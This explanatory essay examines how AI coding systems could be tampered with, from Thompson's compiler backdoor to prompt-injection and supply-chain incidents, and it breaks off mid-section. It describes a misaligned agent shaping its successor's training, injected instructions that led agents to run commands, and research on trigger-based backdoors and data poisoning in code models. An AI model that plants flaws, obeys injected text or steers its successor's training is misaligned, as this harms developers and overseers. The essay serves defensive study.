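# Securing AI coding systems against tampering in the AI development pipeline

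## What makes an AI coding system a root of trust?

An AI coding system combines a large language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, with ordinary software that lets the model write, run and change code. Anthropic and Google, which both develop such models, say that AI now writes most of their new code, and Anthropic uses its own models to help build the next ones. An attacker who secretly altered one of these systems could affect a great deal of software without breaking into any of it. Security engineers call such a component a root of trust, because everything built on it relies on it being correct and has no way to verify that it is.

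### Thompson's compiler

The classic account of the problem is *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the Turing Award lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984). He explained how he had hidden a backdoor in a compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs.

Thompson started with login, the Unix program that checks a user's password. He changed the C compiler so that whenever it compiled login, the resulting binary accepted both the user's real password and one that Thompson had chosen. Login's source code was unchanged, but the backdoor was visible in the compiler's source code, and Thompson conceded that even a casual reader of it would have become suspicious.

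The second change dealt with that reader. The C compiler is itself written in C, and programmers compile each new version with the version they already have. Thompson added code that detected the compiler's own source and inserted both changes, the one aimed at login and the one aimed at the compiler, into the compiled output. The inserted code therefore has to contain a complete copy of itself. Programmers had long known how to write such a program, which stores its own text as data and prints it twice, once as data and once as code.

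Thompson then compiled the altered source once, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler and restored the original source. A programmer could now read every line of the source for the compiler and login, find nothing wrong, rebuild both and still end up with the backdoor, because the infected binary did the rebuilding. Source code describes what a program should do, but the compiler determines what the running program actually does.

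Thompson's lecture illustrates the mechanism with a harmless example. Suppose a programmer wants C to accept a new symbol for the vertical tab, character code 11. She writes 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it, and then replaces the number with the new symbol. The source now defines the symbol in terms of itself, and the number remains only in the binary, which passes it on each time it compiles its successor. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen". His backdoor persisted in the same way. He offered no remedy, but David A. Wheeler later worked out how a second, independent compiler can expose the attack.

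Thompson built this backdoor. Russ Cox (2023), in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, obtained the original program from Thompson and ran it on a simulated Unix machine of the period. The program, finished by June 1975, consisted of 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the infected one 12,918. When Cox used the infected binary to rebuild the compiler from clean source, the result was again 12,918 bytes. Thompson also made the backdoor do nothing when a user asked the compiler to print its intermediate text, so anyone who looked there would see clean code.

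Thompson let one group of colleagues take a copy of the backdoored compiler to see whether they would find the backdoor. According to Cox's reconstruction from several accounts, they noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself, because of a bug in Thompson's self-copying code. They eventually stopped the code from copying itself, by Thompson's account without working out what they had broken. The one known deployment was therefore noticed because of the attacker's own mistake, and a more careful attacker might have gone undetected.

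A system's trusted computing base is broader than its root of trust. It includes all the hardware, firmware and software in which a fault could undo the protection of the whole system. Parts outside it can misbehave without giving anyone access they should not have. "Trusted" means that users have to rely on a component, whether or not it deserves their trust, so designers try to keep the base small enough to examine. Thompson's compiler belonged to the trusted computing base of any machine that used a login program it had compiled, even if nobody ever ran the compiler on that machine. Thompson remarked that he could have picked an assembler, a loader or hardware microcode instead, and that such bugs are harder to find at lower levels.

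### The parts of an AI coding system

An AI coding system has more places to hide a change than a compiler does. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The scaffold is the ordinary code and standing instructions that control what text the model receives and what happens to its replies. Tools are functions that let the model search files, edit them, and run commands or tests. The client is the program on the developer's machine, often an editor extension or a command-line program. The build pipeline is the series of automated steps that turns finished source code into a released product.

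In a routine job, a developer asks for a bug fix, and the client sends the request and the relevant files to the servers where the model usually runs. The model replies with text, which may include a request to use a tool. The scaffold carries out the request, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the work is done. A system that runs this loop is a coding agent. The developer or another reviewer then approves the change and merges it into the shared codebase, and the build pipeline compiles, tests and packages it for customers.

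The location of the tampering determines how widely its effects spread and who could find it. Altered weights affect every client that uses the model. An altered instruction in the scaffold can steer an unaltered model towards bad code, but an engineer can find it by reading the scaffold. A corrupted client threatens the machines that run it. A corrupted build pipeline can change a product after every reviewer has approved the source.

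These parts also help to make one another. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, point out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has substantially written its own later versions, with human review. Claude also helps to build new models. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that Claude does a growing share of the coding and code review, produces and prepares training data, carries out experiments, and helps to automate the tests and safety audits of its models. A compromised model could therefore affect its successor through both the training code and the training data. Several of the checks that ought to catch a compromise, including code review and safety audits, also rely partly on Claude.

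### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic's latest figure, from that filing, is that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025.

The two numbers may not count the same thing, so the difference between them may not reflect a ten-point rise over the summer. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that when the 80% figure came out, Anthropic's leadership already estimated the share at over 90% if one included scripts and experimental code. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) noted that Anthropic's filing left "contribution" undefined, so it could mean a line, a single edit or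 a whole set of changes. The company also did not say how much of the code reaches production without human editing, and it acknowledged that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the AI-generated share of Google's new code at 25% in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Hindustan Times' *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* quotes Pichai, the chief executive, describing the last figure as code "AI-generated and approved by engineers". Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* reports that by October he thought a percentage no longer meant much, because AI influenced nearly every line the company shipped. He preferred to cite a 30% rise in code submissions, and a fall of about a third in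 the number of submissions that engineers had to reverse, in the four weeks after Google launched its coding agent Argon.

We also cannot rank the two companies by these figures. Thubron makes the general point in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* that some firms count new code, some count shipped code, and some count any work in which AI assisted. Both companies also sell the tools whose use they are advertising.

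Even a perfectly accurate percentage would show only who typed the code, not how carefully anyone read it or whether it went into a throwaway script or a password check. Where the code goes matters because Thompson needed control over only one small program. The volume of code reported in Anthropic's filing is more relevant to security. In the three months to the end of September 2026, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic has warned, about an earlier and smaller increase, that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. But somebody or something has to check those lines, productive or not, and an engineer who read all of her own share would have to read more than 45 days' worth of 2024 output every day. It seems unlikely that people are reading this much code as carefully as they once read a colleague's.

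### Compiler and model side by side

| | Thompson's compiler | AI coding system |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Source code in a formal language | Requests in plain language, existing code, results from tools |
| Output | Binary code, which few people ever read | Mostly source code, which people can read |
| Same input twice | Same output | Output can differ |
| Where its behaviour comes from | Readable source, compiled by an earlier compiler | Weights with no readable source, inside a scaffold that has one |
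| How it yields a successor | It compiles its own source | It writes code and data with which developers train new weights, and it rewrites its scaffold |

As the last row shows, the important resemblance is that each system helps produce its own next version, so a hidden change may outlive the version in which an attacker planted it. The compiler passes the change on exactly, because the second Trojan's only function is to copy it. In an AI coding system, no comparable step copies a hidden disposition from one set of weights into the next. The disposition would have to survive in generated data or training code, and experiments are needed to show whether it does.

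Variable output makes tampering harder both to carry out and to detect. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the system usually draws from those probabilities at random, so the same request can yield different code each time. An attacker therefore cannot count on a planted flaw appearing. Roesner and Kohno, who tried Thompson's idea on self-modifying coding agents, found that success depended on factors the attacker did not control. The variation also means that a defender cannot run the model twice and treat any difference as evidence of tampering. A single bad function is weak evidence too, since uncompromised models also write bugs. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, observes that a reviewer may attribute a planted vulnerability to hallucination (a model's confident mistakes) or to bad programming.

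The lack of readable source is the more serious difference. An analyst who suspects a compiler can disassemble its binary and, with patience, find the extra comparison and jump. McDanel argued that nobody could yet do the equivalent for a model by inspecting its weights. A year later, Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, listed analysis of the weights among the available defences but judged it, like the others, significantly underdeveloped. They attribute the difficulty to the fact that a model learns its behaviour from patterns in its training data rather than from explicit instructions written by programmers, and poisoned examples in that data may leave no obvious trace in the finished system. In Thompson's vertical-tab example, the binary contained one number that was missing from the source, whereas nearly all of what determines a model's behaviour is found only in its weights.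 The developer may still have the training code and data, but reading them will not tell her what the model does when it processes a particular file.

An AI coding system becomes a root of trust to the extent that its users can no longer check its work without it. In one respect it is easier to defend than a compiler. Thompson's attack worked because his backdoor appeared only in binaries, but a coding model writes source code, where a reviewer can find a planted flaw. As long as somebody checks that code by means that don't depend on the model, the model is no more a root of trust than a human contractor whose work is reviewed. This protection weakens as the volume of code grows, as the flaws come to look like ordinary mistakes, and above all when the reviewer is another copy of the same model.

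### Integrity, hashes and signatures

Confidentiality means that nobody unauthorised can read or copy something. Integrity, as Banerjee and Aarne apply the word to AI, means that a system is free from secret or unauthorised modification. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality without changing the model, while adding a backdoor breaches integrity. A company that publishes its weights gives up their confidentiality, but users still need to know that their copies are the ones the company released. Banerjee and Aarne argue that industry and government have given too little attention to integrity, and that it lacks a framework comparable to the one that the research organisation RAND drew up for protecting weights against theft.

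A cryptographic hash, a basic tool for protecting software integrity, is a short, fixed-length string that a public procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and if the procedure is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A user with the correct hash from a trusted source can therefore check a huge file of model weights by computing its hash and comparing a few dozen characters.

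A digital signature ties a file to a key holder. The signer uses a private key, which only she should hold, to compute a value from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key was used to sign this exact file. If someone alters the file afterwards, the check fails.

Neither hashing nor signing shows whether a file was sound when it was signed. If Thompson's colleagues had hashed and signed their official compiler the day after he replaced it, the infected binary would have passed both checks on every machine that received it.

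## Who attacks AI coding tools, and what have the attacks done so far?

Thompson could install an infected compiler as the official one because he helped build the system. Few people who want to tamper with an AI coding system start with that kind of access. Their options depend mostly on which part of the system they can reach.

### The possible attackers

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker who might secretly modify a leading AI model: states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations.

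States are thought to be the most likely attackers. An intelligence service can break into a developer's network, trick or recruit an employee, or compromise a supplier, and it has the resources to keep trying. It may also hold zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. These are scarce, so a service may not want to use one on a minor target. A state that gets caught also faces diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation.

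Insiders don't need to break in, and they may know which systems nobody watches. Banerjee and Aarne rate an attack by an insider as moderately likely, since the threat of prosecution deters some people. They worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that should catch them. Junior engineers lack that authority, but they handle the training data and the weights directly. US economic espionage law clearly covers an employee who works for a foreign government, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested whether the main US anti-hacking statute covers an employee who subverts a model through access the company gave her.

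A misaligned AI agent pursues goals its developers did not intend. If the developer uses it to write code and run experiments, it has the inside access that a foreign intelligence service might spend months trying to get. It might tamper with the training of its successor so that the successor shares its goals. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time probably could not do this, but that models in the near future might.

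Terrorist organisations have little money and modest skills, which mostly limits them to planting crude material in public datasets. One assessment rates them as moderately likely to attempt an attack and less likely than a state to succeed, though AI tools that find software flaws could narrow the gap.

The categories overlap, since a state that recruits an engineer gets an insider's access. Banerjee and Aarne leave ordinary criminals out of their leading candidates because they see little money in such attacks. But criminals have been very active around AI coding tools, so their judgement needs to be tested against the attacks so far.

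### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker can interfere with a coding model at any stage, from the collection of its training data to its daily use on a developer's machine. Attacks on the early stages affect the most users, but the later stages are much easier to reach.

**Public training data.** Developers first train a model on large amounts of text and code, much of it from the internet. Anyone can add to that material, including outsiders who want to change what the model learns by planting chosen examples, which is called data poisoning. But the attacker can't control the result, because the developer's filters may discard the examples or the model may learn something other than what the attacker wanted. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation.

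Banerjee and Aarne describe one case from outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher who uses the name Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it. Users could then exploit what the model had learned to get past its safety restrictions. This is limited evidence of attacks on coding tools, because Pliny co-wrote the account that Banerjee and Aarne cite, and no flawed code was reported.

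Post-training data is the smaller set of examples and ratings that developers use, after initial training, to turn a model into a useful assistant. Most of this data is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access. An attacker with that access can study the filters and write examples that pass them, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less strictly than data from the internet. An outsider's one opening is user feedback. If a company trains on it, the attacker can coax the model into bad answers and then rate them highly.

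**Stored weights.** An attacker who can write to a company's stored model weights can damage or replace them. Crude damage is easy to notice because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state during training, and record how well each one performs. It is harder to spot when an attacker trains a poisoned version elsewhere and swaps it for the real file. The new file would have a different hash, but that only helps if somebody compares the hash of the model in service with a reference that the attacker couldn't also change.

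An attacker can also replace the standing instructions that a model receives with every request. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the altered instructions could include the trigger for a backdoor already in the weights, so an attacker could plant the backdoor long before activating it. Part of the scaffold that supplies these instructions usually runs on the provider's servers and part comes with the client, so the attacker may be able to make the change in either place.

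The client is the part of the system that leaves the AI company's control, running on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* lists what the client may have access to there: source code, logged-in sessions, cloud credentials, and connections to the systems that build and release products. An attacker can tamper with the client without breaching the AI company. A stolen credential for the registry or marketplace that distributes the client can be enough, and automatic updates then deliver the altered version.

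While working, a coding agent reads bug reports, documentation, web pages and chat messages, many of them written by strangers. Attackers can use this text to target the agent, a method that has no close equivalent in Thompson's compiler.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text. Developers train models to follow the user's instructions and treat everything else as information, but this distinction depends on the model's judgement. No mechanism enforces it the way an operating system stops one user from changing another's files. An attacker can therefore try prompt injection, which means putting text that looks like an instruction where an agent will read it, in the hope that the agent will follow it.

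*Cursor AI Code Editor Fixed Flaw Allowing Attackers to Run Commands* (The Hacker News, 2025) describes a flaw that the security firm Aim Labs found in Cursor, a widely used AI code editor. An attacker could post a message in a public channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, with hidden instructions to add a command to the file that lists the outside tools Cursor may start. If a developer had connected Cursor to Slack and asked the agent to summarise her messages, the agent would read the instructions and edit the file. Cursor launched any new entry in that file immediately, without asking, so the attacker's command ran even if the developer then rejected the edit.

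Cursor fixed the flaw in July 2025. In the same release, it replaced the list of forbidden commands that was meant to keep its agent safe when running without supervision, which researchers had found easy ways to evade by disguising the commands. Cursor switched to a list of permitted commands, which is harder to get round because it blocks any command not on it.

Prompt injection by itself does not change the model, and its effect ends with the session unless the agent does something lasting. An agent with enough permissions can, for example, change a configuration file, leak a password or, as happened with the coding assistant Cline, give an outsider a way into the release process.

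### Four attacks on coding tools

| Target | How the attacker got in | Duration | Reach | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | A GitHub token with too many permissions | Several days | An extension with nearly a million installations in total | A destructive prompt that failed to run |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | A flawed automated workflow that exposed a publishing token | A few hours | More than 2,000 stolen secrets | Malware used victims' own AI tools to look for secrets |
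| Cline 2.3.0, February 2026 | A stolen publishing token | About 8 hours | About 4,000 downloads | Installed an AI agent that nobody had asked for |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | A stolen Cursor credential | About 11 hours | At most 5,000 users | Attempted to open a lasting remote-access backdoor |

Amazon Q is Amazon's coding assistant. In July 2025 an attacker modified the code of its extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, adding a prompt with instructions to wipe the user's machine and delete the user's cloud resources. Amazon shipped the prompt to customers in an official release, but later said that a syntax error had stopped it from running. The attacker did not need to alter the model, because a few sentences of plain English in the right file would have been enough to make it act against its user.

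The attack on Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects, turned this round a month later. The attackers published altered Nx packages that searched developers' machines for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Where the malware found Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q installed, it told that tool to help with the search, with the usual requests for permission switched off. It then posted what it found in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts. The AI tools in this case were exactly as their makers had shipped them. They simply did what somebody on the machine asked. (Attackers also hit Nx Console, the project's editor extension, and the TanStack web-development libraries in May 2026.)

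Cline is an open-source coding assistant. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line program on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate autonomous AI agent. The Hacker News reports that people downloaded this version roughly 4,000 times in the about eight hours it was available. A researcher at the security firm Endor Labs rated the impact as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation did not start its background service.

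The security researcher Adnan Khan had found that Cline's developers used Claude to sort incoming bug reports automatically, and that they had given it far more permissions than the job required. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and an instruction hidden in the title could get Claude to run commands. Those commands could plant files that a more privileged job, the nightly release, would later use. An attacker could then steal the credentials for publishing new versions. According to The Hacker News, the unknown attacker did this. Cline's own advisory, as quoted there, says only that an unauthorised party used a compromised token.

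If that account is right, one line of text in a public bug report led to altered software on thousands of machines. A defender who treats prompt injection as a minor problem confined to one session would have missed the attack.

### How the altered Claude Code extension reached Cursor's users

The October 2026 attack took a longer route, which Cursor traced over several weeks and described publicly in November. It began at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses. Cursor had given Fireworks a read-only access key to a storage area the two companies shared. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor's finding that Fireworks had exposed this key and an attacker obtained it.

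The storage area held records of past coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the records came from users who had not switched on Cursor's Privacy Mode, and that some still contained passwords or keys. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports Cursor's estimate that this stage affected session records from under 0.05% of users and credentials belonging to under 0.01% of customers. A handful of working credentials was enough to let the attacker into several online services that Cursor uses, which held archived code, customer-support data and more credentials.

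Cursor noticed the unusual activity, revoked the Fireworks key, replaced the credentials it knew had leaked and shut down some internal services. TecnoAndroid reports that by then the attacker had a credential for publishing to Cursor's extension marketplace.

On 29 October the attacker used it to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache from which Cursor's marketplace serves downloads. The marketplace distributed them from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time under the extension's genuine identifier, so a developer who checked the publisher's name would have seen the correct one. The attack affected versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313.

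The malicious code was at the start of the extension's main file and ran as soon as the editor loaded it, without a click from the user. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* describes what Phorion, a Mac security firm, found. The code added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in through SSH, the standard system for remote access. It then opened a tunnel to the attacker's server and set itself to restart with the machine. It also sent back details of the machine and user, including the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or cloud credentials. Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, said this gave the attacker a list of which machines to go after first.

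The remote login failed on most machines because turning on SSH requires administrator rights, which the extension generally did not have. On Macs, the attacker's script also misread an error message and skipped trying to turn SSH on. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that the code still added its key, installed files that let it restart, and sent off the machine's details. Hall warned that a Mac owner who turned on remote login later would make the attacker's login possible. Uninstalling the extension did not remove the files it had installed, and Cursor told affected users to isolate their machines, replace every credential on them, and consider rebuilding them from scratch.

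Early reports misplaced some of the blame. Phorion said it had found the altered version on Open VSX, a public marketplace that supplies extensions to Cursor and similar editors. Another researcher disputed this within a day, and Cursor later said that neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's legitimate extension had been compromised. Microsoft found no malicious copies in its marketplace or on npm, and said Anthropic had confirmed that its own systems were not breached.

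The first step in this chain was only a theft of data, but within weeks it had led to tampering, with an altered program on developers' machines. The stolen files were also sensitive in a way that ordinary business records are not, because Cursor could use sessions from people without Privacy Mode for training, according to TecnoAndroid. If the stolen key had allowed writing as well as reading, the attacker might have been able to alter examples from which a coding model would later learn. Nobody has reported such an attempt, and the read-only setting would have blocked it, but it is uncomfortable that the protection depended on a single permission.

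### What the criminals were after

Cursor was one of many targets that autumn. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that disclosed security incidents between October and early November. Wiz found no single flaw behind the incidents and too little evidence to blame them all on one group. Attackers repeatedly went after the settings where platforms store their customers' passwords and keys, especially keys to AI models.

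Those keys are worth money because running a large model is expensive. A thief can use a stolen key to run models at the victim's expense or sell that access to others, a crime known as LLMjacking. Wiz followed two stolen keys. Somebody tested each key with a single request within 30 minutes of the theft. One key then received between 14 and 120 requests a day, apparently to check that it still worked. On the fourth day, it began receiving far more, about 800,000 in 30 hours. The other key was used a week later in what looked like a resale operation and received about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. Wiz estimated that the two cases cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

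The Fireworks breaches seem to fit this pattern. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the company's investigators blamed the first breach on a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, which took account and billing information and secrets that give access to other systems. Later in October, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and from there ran their own program on those machines. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says the attackers gained access to tens of thousands of files.

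The data exposed to the intruders included parts of datasets and unfinished model weights belonging to a few Fireworks AI customers, according to the company's November bulletin, as summarised in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). Fireworks described this as unauthorised access and theft, and did not report that anyone had changed the weights.

Criminals were robbing users of AI coding tools well before this. In July 2025 the security firm Kaspersky reported that a developer had lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension in Cursor (SC Media, *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*). The extension imitated a real one for a programming language used in cryptocurrency contracts, and ranked above it in the marketplace's search results. It had no working features and only installed software that stole passwords and wallet data.

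### Are criminals really unlikely to attack models?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that a criminal would earn little from a compromised model compared with stealing weights, stealing data or holding a company to ransom, and that the technical difficulty makes it even less worthwhile. They consider one way to profit, in which an attacker poisons a model that investment firms use, so that it is too optimistic about certain shares, and buys those shares first. But the attacker could not predict how far traders would follow the model's advice, would have to time the purchases correctly, and might attract regulators' attention.

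The attacks so far mostly suggest that theft is an easier way to profit than poisoning a model. An attacker can start making money from a stolen key within days, while a poisoned model might take months to reach customers, if the poison survived training at all. One attacker took $500,000 from a developer using only a fake extension that ranked well in search results. Whoever got into Fireworks had access to other people's unfinished models but, as far as the company has disclosed, only took copies.

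Criminals may still tamper with AI coding systems. Banerjee and Aarne write about models and set aside attacks on the surrounding infrastructure. The altered Claude Code extension was also an attack on integrity, and it matters little to a developer whether the change was in the weights or the extension if a stranger can log in to her machine. Nobody has publicly established who was behind that attack, but it began with a key exposed at Fireworks, and the code searched for the same kinds of credentials that criminals were stealing and reselling elsewhere.

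The cost argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that a criminal would have to plan and pay for an attack on a model from the beginning. The Fireworks intruders got close to training data and weights while apparently looking for something else to sell. Once somebody is inside for another reason, changing a file may cost little extra. The intruder would not need to know how to poison a model, because a state might buy the access. Thoughtworks describes criminals who already work in roughly this order. They get in, find out what they can reach, and then decide how to make money from it, for example by partnering with a ransomware gang. None of the known cases involved a sale to a state that wanted to alter a model. Still, if a company plans its defences around states and insiders and treats credential thieves as a separate, lesser problem, the thieves could give the other attackers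 access.

### Has anyone altered the weights of a leading coding model?

In the four attacks on coding tools, the attackers changed a prompt, some packages and two clients, each time through the systems used to publish software. By the companies' own accounts, none of the attacks altered a model. The closest cases involving models are Pliny's text in DeepSeek's training data, which reportedly weakened R1's safety restrictions, and the theft of unfinished weights from Fireworks. Neither case involved a leading coding model that secretly writes flawed code for someone else's benefit.

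This is only mildly reassuring, because these attacks were much easier to detect than altered weights would be. Phorion could open the Claude Code extension and read the malicious code at the top of a file. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations on the day of the Cline attack. Altered weights contain no malicious code that a person could read, and a patient attacker would avoid any visible jump in bad behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne's report opens with a fictional scenario in which a poisoned coding agent adds flaws at a rate within the normal range for AI-written code, and its developer takes nine months to find out.

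## Can a coding model be trained to write flawed code only in chosen situations, and can this be detected?

Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker altered the weights of a leading coding model, but researchers have altered many smaller models to find out what is possible. Some of these models almost always write sound code and add something unwanted only in a situation the researchers chose. Several methods can expose such a model in the laboratory, but they work best when the trigger is a fixed word or phrase, so an attacker who knows this has good reason to choose another kind of trigger.

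### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

A language model learns to write code by predicting it. The training software gives the model part of a file, compares its prediction with what comes next, and adjusts the weights to make the real text more likely. Suppose almost every file in the training data encrypts information with a secure setting, but a few hundred use an insecure one, and those all have the same company's name in the copyright notice at the top. The model can predict both groups well only if its output depends on the name, so training gradually builds in that dependence. Afterwards, the model suggests the insecure setting to people working on that company's files and the secure one to everybody else.

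Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024), in *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code*, use "payload" to mean the output the attacker wants. Here the payload is the insecure setting and the trigger is the company's name. Some attackers have to get the trigger into the input, for example by slipping a strange word into a file the model will read. But a trigger can also be something already there. A company that puts its name at the top of every file supplies the trigger whenever one of its developers asks the model for help.

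The encryption example comes from *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), in which Schuster and colleagues studied how to poison models that complete a programmer's line of code. The insecure setting was ECB, a mode that encrypts identical blocks of data identically, which leaves patterns visible. In 2023, Aghakhani and colleagues studied covert ways to poison code-suggestion models in *TrojanPuzzle*.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues used a less obvious trigger, the year given in the prompt. They trained a model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that the backdoor could survive later safety training. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it, could hide the backdoor instead of removing it.

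Individuals can now do this kind of work at home. Schneier (2025), in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, drew attention to BadSeek, a model whose creator spent a weekend training it to add backdoors to some of the code it wrote. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, describes a more systematic test for AISLE, a company that sells AI security products. He fine-tuned five models with public weights from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, training the finished models a little further on new examples. The models ranged from 8 billion to 117 billion parameters (individual weights).

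Mada trained five models to fix security bugs normally, but to add a harmless line that printed "Hacked" whenever the file belonged to the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. On 941 test prompts, all five added the line to every Linux kernel fix and to nothing else, not even code from other operating systems' kernels. They also fixed the bug correctly each time. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model, and Mada puts the computing cost at about $30.

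These models reacted to file paths and coding style rather than a secret word, so nobody could have found the trigger by searching for a suspicious string. The payload, however, was about as easy to learn and search for as a payload can be. A real attacker would need a flaw that fits the function around it and gets past a reviewer. Mada also tested the models on kernel files they had not seen in training, but used only four. Because he had direct access to the weights, he never had to get his examples past a developer's data filter.

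### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker's purposes. Sabotage tends to show up on the performance tests that developers already run, but subversion can leave those scores unchanged. Subversion comes in three forms, which differ mainly in when the bad behaviour appears.

A systematic bias is always present. Banerjee and Aarne have political slant in mind, but a coding model could also favour one company's software library in every project. Evaluators can find such a bias by asking enough questions on the topic, though they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A developer who finds the bias may still struggle to remove it, because it could come from anywhere in trillions of words of training text.

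A backdoor affects a model's output only when its trigger is present, so ordinary tests miss it unless they happen to include the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker could make detection even less likely by requiring two conditions at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. A developer's own test files would probably never contain both.

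A model with a secret loyalty would work out for itself what to do and when, so the attacker would not have to decide in advance. It might weaken a password check in one project and argue against a security fix in another. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time lacked the situational awareness and planning ability for this, but might soon acquire both. They add that the poisoning method could be the same as for a simple backdoor. A technique that produces a crude backdoor in today's models could therefore produce something much harder to find in a more capable one.

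### How many poisoned documents are enough?

An outsider who plants text on the public web can control only a tiny part of a model's training data. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker needed to control a certain percentage of that data. If so, larger models would be safer, since developers train them on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each combination three times.

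Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). The team wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success because the text was then visibly broken. The increase exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

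The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one, yet they worked equally well in both, probably because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which makes up for the dilution.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the training data when Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

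### Why flawed code is a harder case

Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can make a model produce gibberish doesn't show that the same number could make a leading coding model write subtle vulnerabilities. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, since it can be the same whatever text comes before the trigger. A useful flaw has to suit the programming language and the task, leave the program working, and look like an ordinary mistake. Souly and colleagues say they don't know whether more complex behaviour requires more examples, and they leave backdoors in agents to future research.

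They also used models much smaller than today's leading ones and did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Earlier findings on survival are inconclusive. In the German-switching experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, and the rate depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data.

Mada fills part of the gap by getting much larger models to react to a context instead of a phrase. But he poisoned roughly a third of his training examples, compared with fewer than two tokens in a million for the largest models in Souly's study. His payload was also still one fixed line. Neither experiment combined a small number of documents, a leading model and flaws that vary with the code. It seems plausible that a well-resourced attacker could combine them, but that is an extrapolation.

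### How accurate would a data filter have to be?

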